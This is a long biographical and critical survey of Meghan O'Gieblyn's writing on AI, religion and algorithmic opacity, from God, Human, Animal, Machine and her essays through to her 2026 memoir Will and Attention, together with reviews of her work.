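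Her example of a machine with hidden reasons is AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go. In *Good Shepherds*, O'Gieblyn describes its 2016 match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Partway through, AlphaGo made a move so strange that everyone in the room took it for a mistake, and it went on to win. Its creator could not explain the move. AlphaGo had learned its strategy from hundreds of thousands of human games, rather than from rules someone wrote, by adjusting a very large network of numbers until it played well. Those numbers produce a move but do not include a reason a person could read.

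In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, argued that with enough data, scientists could stop looking for causes, because "correlation is enough". O'Gieblyn mentions Google Translate, which learned to turn English into French by scanning Canadian documents in both languages, without a model of either. She thinks Anderson's proposal returns people to the position of Job, who never got an explanation. In chapters excerpted in MindBlog's *The Data Deluge* (2023), she applies the comparison to people who lose a job or cannot get a loan because of a calculation that nobody can explain to them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had drawn the same parallel in describing "Dataism", a faith in data whose followers accept that the human brain cannot understand the algorithms it obeys.

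O'Gieblyn denies that the machines have the superhuman insight believers attribute to God. Their data come from human history, including its prejudices. She cites ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which was far more likely to wrongly give black defendants high scores. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but other facts, such as income or earlier encounters with the police, can carry the same information. People who defer to such a system as a higher intelligence are therefore deferring to their own past without recognising it.

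She concludes that people should not trust machines with questions about justice or what makes a life good. MindBlog quotes her saying that doing so abdicates "our duty to create meaning from our empirical observations". She told Publishers Weekly that people have long looked elsewhere to avoid this work, and that they now expect algorithms to serve as oracles on moral decisions. In her interview with Wenger, she asked whether people want tools from technology or "some kind of oracle".

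Her case is stronger for court decisions than for medical scans. A patient can reasonably accept an unexplained scan result if the program has a good record, just as patients take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. A defendant facing prison needs reasons, because without them there is nothing to dispute.

The comparison with Calvin's God also fails in one important respect. If God's will defines justice, no evidence could show that God was unjust. But ProPublica found evidence against COMPAS without looking inside the program, by comparing its scores with what defendants went on to do. A court can also stop using the software. O'Gieblyn's parallel is therefore more accurate about the people who defer to algorithms than about the algorithms themselves, and she most wants to change that deference.

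"Good Shepherds" ends by recommending that people give up the need for certainty and accept life as a mystery. The obvious reason not to accept algorithms in the same spirit is that companies choose to build and sell them, and people can hold those companies responsible.

### Reception

Reviewers praised the book's range. Becca Rothfeld, in a New York Times review excerpted on O'Gieblyn's website, called it "a hybrid beast", part history, criticism and philosophy but also "crucially, a memoir". Art Edwards, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, admired her ability to distil difficult thinkers. He also wondered whether the meanest people on the internet would get into the Singularity, and what would happen if Apple and Google each ran one and competed for his soul.

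Mattyasovszky read the book in the summer of 2022, while he was in charge of business development at a university's AI research institute. The dogmatism there had been bothering him, and the book helped him see that it resembled that of the Catholic Church he grew up in. He thought the book explained people's relationship to AI better than anything published since.

Kirkus Reviews called *God, Human, Animal, Machine* "occasionally knotty". The blogger Rolph Recto (2022), in *God, Human, Animal, Machine by Meghan O’Gieblyn*, called the book meandering and noted that it quotes freely from Jessica Riskin's *The Restless Clock*, a history of the idea that nature has its own agency. He saw O'Gieblyn's book as an extension of Riskin's thesis, but especially liked the analogy with Calvin's God.

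Jag Bhalla raised the most substantial reservation in "Why Data Isn't Divine", his October 2021 review for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He was enthusiastic about the book but thought O'Gieblyn sometimes gave "undue deference to tech titan prophecies". He said she wrote too respectfully about IBM's Watson and about AI that diagnoses cancer. He cited a study in *The BMJ* in which 34 of 36 AI programs for breast cancer screening were less accurate than a single radiologist.

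"Good Shepherds" had said without qualification that algorithms could predict cancer better than doctors. Bhalla was right about the evidence at the time, but it has since improved. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. That supports O'Gieblyn's confidence in the technology more than her exact claim, because radiologists were still reading the scans. Her argument about trust also doesn't depend on the machines performing well. If an opaque system makes more mistakes than its makers admit, the people it is used to judge have even more reason to ask for an explanation.

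In February 2022, *God, Human, Animal, Machine* was named one of five finalists for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize in science and technology (*Mariana Enriquez, Michael Connelly, S.A. Cosby among L.A. Times Book Prize finalists*, Los Angeles Times, 2022). In 2023 the American Academy of Arts and Letters gave O'Gieblyn its Benjamin H. Danks Award, according to Penguin Random House.

### "Cloud Support"

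O'Gieblyn began "Cloud Support", an advice column for Wired, in 2020, before the book came out. The name alludes to a technical help desk, and she used the column to discuss philosophical problems through ordinary people's dealings with technology. Wenger's interview introduced her as the magazine's "spiritual advisor".

The November 2021 column was about tormenting characters in video games, a problem similar to that of Aibo, the robot dog. If the characters feel nothing, any harm must come from what the habit does to the player. The discomfort some players feel may be the same reflex that made O'Gieblyn's husband lean down to pet Aibo when it whimpered.

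The date of O'Gieblyn's latest column is unclear. The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism with Meghan O’Gieblyn* called her an advice columnist at Wired in April 2024, and the biography printed with Mattyasovszky's interview that autumn says she writes "Cloud Support". In November 2025 her website still gave the column's dates as "2020-present". Author biographies often go out of date, so none of these sources shows that she was still publishing new columns.

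## Essays on AI and the memoir Will and Attention, 2021 to 2026

### "Babel" and "Routine Maintenance"

n+1 published O'Gieblyn's essay "Babel" in summer 2021, the same season as *God, Human, Animal, Machine*. Its subject is GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Languagehat's *Babel*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, includes a friend's description of GPT-3 as "autocomplete on crack". The few writers who had heard of it called its work derivative, and O'Gieblyn was tempted to ask them what contemporary literature they were reading. She thought the programmers on Reddit were readier to face the facts when they wondered how much of their own writing was autocomplete.

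When O'Gieblyn's writing stalled, she tried writing under hypnosis, and the words came without apparent thought. Rereading them, she found an inverted line of Ezra Pound's and a phrase from *Lolita*. Mistaking a memory for an invention in this way is called cryptomnesia. Language models similarly reproduce text from their training data. She cited a 2019 study in which about 1 per cent of GPT-2's output was copied word for word, and she noticed that a poem by its successor, GPT-3, ended with a stanza of Byron's.

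O'Gieblyn had been reading her hypnosis texts like scripture, waiting for them to reveal a meaning. A friend texted her that she got to decide what was meaningful, and she concludes in the essay that a conscious person has to make that decision. David Eddyshaw, a commenter on Languagehat, objected to the comparison on which the essay relies, writing that a process can run without conscious input and still not be machine-like.

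"Routine Maintenance", in the January 2022 issue of Harper's, asks what habit is worth when machines do so much by routine. It begins with the Benedictines, who in one account of modernity's origins invented the idea of doing the same thing at the same time every day (RealClearBooks, *Embracing Habit in an Automated World*, 2021). According to the magazine's podcast page (Harper's Magazine, *Routine Maintenance*, 2022), she concludes that good habits leave room for contemplation and protect people from mindlessness. Near the end, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Routine maintenance* (2022), she says that even ingrained human habits come with sensations that make a person stop when something goes wrong, as when someone drives home to an old address. Plenty of machines also detect and correct errors, so her distinction depends on the further point that a person who stops can ask whether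 the habit was worth having.

The Baffler published a third essay, "Sentience and Sensibility".

### AI risk and machine consciousness

O'Gieblyn made her most direct statements about AI risk in *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (The Nation, 2024), an interview with Paris Marx for the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. She compared the AI debate to an old split among American Protestants. Premillennialists, including her family, expected the world to get worse until God destroyed it and rescued the elect. Postmillennialists thought Christians could build something like the kingdom on earth, for example by helping the poor. Techno-optimists remind her of the postmillennialists, and people who warn that AI may wipe out humanity remind her of the premillennialists. She said the two outlooks "feed off of one another" and crowd out practical discussion of the harm technology is already doing.

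The comparison is weaker for the pessimists. Her family believed that nobody could prevent the apocalypse, but most people who warn about AI do so because they think people can prevent a catastrophe. Their forecasts, like those of the Singularity, may be correct even if they sound religious. O'Gieblyn does not appear to have said how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, or whether she thinks the warnings are false.

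She was harsher about longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the far future. While writing her book around 2019 and 2020, she had worried that transhumanism was out of date. Then she came across longtermism and decided it was the same set of ideas under a new name. It reminded her of her childhood church, which had no interest in climate change because it expected God to destroy the world anyway. She called longtermism "a way to escape historical responsibility". Longtermists would reply that preventing a catastrophe also protects people alive today.

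She told Marx there was no real evidence that machines would ever have first-person experience. Human minds came out of millions of years of shared evolution, and whatever is developing in computers has a different history. But she had argued in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* that consciousness can only be observed from the inside. If so, outside evidence would be missing even for a conscious machine, so its absence counts for little. Her position supports doubt about conscious machines better than confidence that there will never be any.

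She also applied the point to chatbots that imitate the dead. Kurzweil made one from his father's papers, and his daughter Amy Kurzweil describes talking to it in her graphic memoir *Artificial*. O'Gieblyn thought people who want to speak to the dead want contact with a person, and she could not see how a program that only predicts what that person would have said would comfort them.

Kurzweil had emailed her after "Ghost in the Cloud" came out to say he liked it. He told her that anyone describing something transcendent has to use metaphors, and that his are technological while those of religious people are pre-modern. She thought he was implying that they were all talking about the same thing. The email is evidence that Kurzweil accepts the resemblance, but not that he got his ideas from Christianity. He later sent her a copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, signed and inscribed "Meghan,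 enjoy the age of spiritual machines".

O'Gieblyn objected most firmly to the idea that AI is inevitable. She was troubled that the people building it treat it as the next stage of evolution, and that others who dislike it accept it for the same reason. She argued that anyone who does not believe God or history has a plan must admit that people are deciding to build these systems, and "then we have choices to make".

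### Two essays of 2026

In summer 2026 O'Gieblyn published two essays that approach AI through feminism. The New York Review of Books' *Against AI* (2026), a newsletter for the magazine's June 25 issue, introduced "'We Did Our Best!'". Years earlier, a friend who had just had her first child asked O'Gieblyn whether AI research, a field about 70 per cent male, existed because men envied women's ability to create life. The friend thought the answer was obvious, but O'Gieblyn had doubts. While writing her book about AI that year, she had found that researchers of both sexes confused "product and progeny". If anything, the women were more likely to talk about raising their machines, and some confessed to maternal feelings.

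Her example is the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who traced her breakthrough in computer vision to an insight about childhood. In a 2015 TED Talk, with a photograph of her son on the screen behind her, Li said that nobody tells children how to see and that they learn from real-world examples. The comparison helped engineers by suggesting that they train a program on a great many examples, but it isn't evidence that the program resembles a child in any other way. O'Gieblyn described this slide from useful metaphor to literal belief in *God, Human, Animal, Machine*. A literal belief in machine children could affect how researchers think about their responsibilities, because a parent is not usually to blame for everything a grown child does, whereas a manufacturer may be liable for a product.

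O'Gieblyn makes the longer argument in *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, published in The Yale Review as part of a collection called *What Was AI?*. The theorist Donna Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985, when many American feminists saw technology as a tool of male power and felt closer to nature. Haraway offered them the cyborg, a part-human, part-machine creature without parents or gender. She argued that the old divisions between human and machine, or nature and culture, no longer held. She saw communications technology as a system of control, but one that feminists could rewrite because it was made of information.

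O'Gieblyn asks why this has not happened now that the machines are here. She cites economic evidence, including that women are 22 percentage points less likely than men in the same roles to use AI at work, and studies suggesting that automation will most affect jobs that women generally hold. Companies sell chatbots to professional women much as they sold dishwashers to housewives in the 1950s. Haraway's dream of people redesigning their own bodies has turned into the wellness industry. O'Gieblyn sees a woman who tracks her blood oxygen and takes pills to concentrate for ten hours at a computer as less like a cyborg than like a hamster trying to stay on its wheel.

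She also thinks the cyborg has become the wrong monster. It was shocking because anyone could see where the metal met the flesh, but people often cannot find that boundary in generated text and images. O'Gieblyn proposes the wraith instead, a ghostly double of a real person. Her examples are deepfake pornography, which uses a woman's face and body without her consent, and the ChatGPT voice that sounded eerily like Scarlett Johansson's after Johansson had refused OpenAI permission to use hers. She extends the image to "ghost work", the labour of contractors who label training data, some of them for two dollars an hour, so that AI appears to run by itself. The wraith fits the first two cases better, because ghost work hides real people rather than putting them on display.

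Haraway foresaw some of this, predicting that work would become insecure and move into the home, and that scattered workers would find it hard to organise. But she gave few suggestions for subverting the new systems. O'Gieblyn writes that these systems have since become so opaque that the companies building them resort to "gnostic methods" to work out what happens inside them.

Regulation is the one practical response the essay discusses. Feminists have mostly sought laws against abusive deepfakes, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 and a bill from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would help victims seek redress. O'Gieblyn does not object to these laws, but she notes that they cast women as "dour sheriffs" in an industry run by cowboys, and that drawing firm boundaries is nearly the opposite of what Haraway wanted. She seems to have taken no public position on broader regulation, such as licensing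 AI developers or limiting what they may build.

Her own answer depends on reading Haraway less literally. The tools Haraway wanted feminists to seize were mainly stories, and her cyborg politics was a "struggle against perfect communication". Language models are designed to make communication efficient and learn from historical data, so O'Gieblyn thinks they steer people towards familiar solutions and conventional wisdom. She calls the creation of new stories "antithetical to the very premise of machine learning" and urges people to reject the models' narrow limits and tell open-ended stories about the future.

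The claim about machine learning is too strong. Human writers also learn from the past, as her hypnosis texts had shown in "Babel", and AlphaGo had trained on old games before it made its strange move in Seoul. In 2021 she had found GPT-3's writing "beautifully surreal", with its flame-coloured moths and fires exploding underwater. She now had in mind commercial assistants that produce templates and tidy summaries, and her complaint is more convincing about them than about the technology as a whole. She says the writer Legacy Russell, who wants people to "glitch" digital platforms, is as vague as Haraway about what anyone should do, but her own proposal isn't much more definite.

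### Will and Attention

Doubleday published *Will and Attention*, O'Gieblyn's first full memoir, on October 6, 2026. It was her first book since receiving the 2023 Benjamin H. Danks Award. She told Carrigan (2026), in *Author Interview*, that the book began as notes on her reading during a personal crisis and became much more personal than she had intended. In her late thirties, she started going to Mass and met with a priest about becoming Catholic, but she did not convert. About a year later, after eleven years sober, she began drinking again and hid it for ten months.

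She had kept the Masses secret too, at least from her husband. In his Commonweal review, *We Are Double*, Todd Shy connects the two episodes through her wish to escape her own thinking. He quotes her "profound longing to lose myself" in the rituals of the Mass or in a blackout.

In the book, O'Gieblyn asks why people do what they know is bad for them. Craker (2026) begins *Can We Cure Our Faults?*, a review for the Christian magazine Sojourners, with the ancient Greek view that a person who knows better will do better. Neither knowledge nor resolve had helped O'Gieblyn. She calls the Greek idea "totally alien" and sides with the apostle Paul, who wrote that he did the very thing he hated.

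Around 2022 O'Gieblyn came across a line by Simone Weil, a French philosopher and mystic who died during the Second World War, advising people to try to cure their faults "by attention and not by will". She pinned it above her desk, according to *From Addiction to a Godless Grace with Meghan O’Gieblyn* (Paulson, 2026). Weil thought that the will controls little more than a few muscles. It can make someone put down a drink but can't make her stop wanting it, so she has to keep overcoming part of herself. Attention in Weil's sense is closer to waiting. A person holds back her thoughts and wishes and looks steadily at something outside herself, and over time she may come to want different things.

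O'Gieblyn was at first bewildered by what Weil meant by attention, though she knew it was not what people mean when they worry about phones and attention spans. Shy observes that the question in her book is moral: "What must I pay attention to?" Cummins (2026), in *Will and Attention by Meghan O’Gieblyn*, quotes one of her attempts at a definition, in which attention is how people exercise their desire for truth and the good, "by teaching ourselves to want it".

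But teaching oneself to want something sounds like an effort of will. William James, whom O'Gieblyn also discusses in the book, thought the essential act of will was the effort to keep one's attention on an idea, which would make Weil's contrast a difference of degree. A defender of Weil could answer that the two efforts have different objects, since someone resolving not to drink has to keep thinking about drink, while someone absorbed in music does not. The memoir can't settle the matter, because O'Gieblyn had stayed sober for eleven years with the help of recovery groups before Weil's line meant anything to her. She also wrote about the subject that autumn in a September New Yorker review of a book by the psychologist Angela Duckworth, headlined "Is Will Power Overrated?"

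The memoir also returns to the problem of evil. In a passage that Cummins quotes, O'Gieblyn describes a spiritual life in which a person must love everything, good and bad, "because it is part of the divine order". This is close to what her professors at Moody told her when she objected to hell, except that they were asking her to accept the damnation of other people and she is now writing about accepting her own fate. Accepting one's own suffering doesn't answer Ivan Karamazov's complaint, which was about the suffering of others.

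### The "lost and found" story

O'Gieblyn had told her life as a story for more than a decade. In recovery meetings she described how she had been lost and was now found, and in her essays about leaving the church she reversed the order. Then she went back to both religion and alcohol, and because neither version fitted, she asked herself whether she still had a story.

O'Gieblyn also objects to memoir in general, because a memoirist claims to tell the story of a life while still living it. In her conversation with Palattella, published in The Point on the day the book came out, she said that Augustine solved this problem in his *Confessions* by dying and continuing to live. Once he is born again, he can look back on his old life as though it were over. O'Gieblyn came to think of this vantage point as a fiction. She had criticized people who expect algorithms to give them a view from outside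 the human position, and here she made a similar criticism of her own earlier writing. The book's introduction says that autobiography "is, or should be, an impossible form".

She found a better model in the conversion narratives of seventeenth-century Protestants, who often came to God, slid back into their old lives and returned, sometimes repeatedly. Her own book is circular in the same way. She told David Y. in an interview for The Rumpus, *In the Sickness Lies the Cure* (2026), that some early passages still reflected a belief that drinking was dramatic and interesting. She kept those beliefs because they had been part of the experience, then went back and added a more distant perspective, from which she recognised them as lies.

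O'Gieblyn accepts that correcting a lie assumes there is a truth to compare it with. She told David Y. that she believed there was a definitive truth about herself, if only because she had known its opposite, self-deception, during her addiction. But she doubts that a writer can get enough distance from her own life to state that truth once and for all. Telling the story in public helps, because other people can hold her to account.

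Readers may still find a "lost and found" story in the book. Carrigan suggested to O'Gieblyn that she ends up "somewhere completely different, more spiritual". In the last scene, as Cummins describes it, she is on an Italian beach, watching young people dive from a cliff among dangerous rocks. She reflects that the shocking thing about existence is that the universe ever produced "anything but rocks". The scene reads like an arrival, though the earlier chapters give good reason to expect another relapse into doubt.

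### Reviews of the memoir

Early reviews of the memoir were warm. Craker called it "bracing", and Shy called it "extraordinary". Shy thought it read like a book from an older era, when people assumed their inner lives were part of the meaning of the cosmos, and he found it especially resonant now that companies are racing to build humanlike intelligence. The Shelf Awareness review, *Will and Attention* (2026), presented the memoir as a continuation of O'Gieblyn's writing on technology and religion in which she now examines herself, and praised its "stunning clarity".

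Cummins, who had admired O'Gieblyn for her lucidity, was shocked to learn what the new book was about. She seemed to him to be two people, the writer he knew from her essays and a hidden woman who was drinking. The book won him over, but he wondered whether her drive to explain everything through ideas was "another form of addiction". He meant this mostly as praise, since he thought the thinking was more alive on the page than the drinking. The question is still a fair one for a book about attention, because Weil's advice requires a person to stop explaining for a while and look.

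James Wood reviewed the memoir in The New Yorker, and Literary Hub's *5 Book Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2026) included his review in its October 22 selection. The New York Times named the memoir a Notable Book of 2026, according to Hachette Australia's publisher page for *Will and Attention*.
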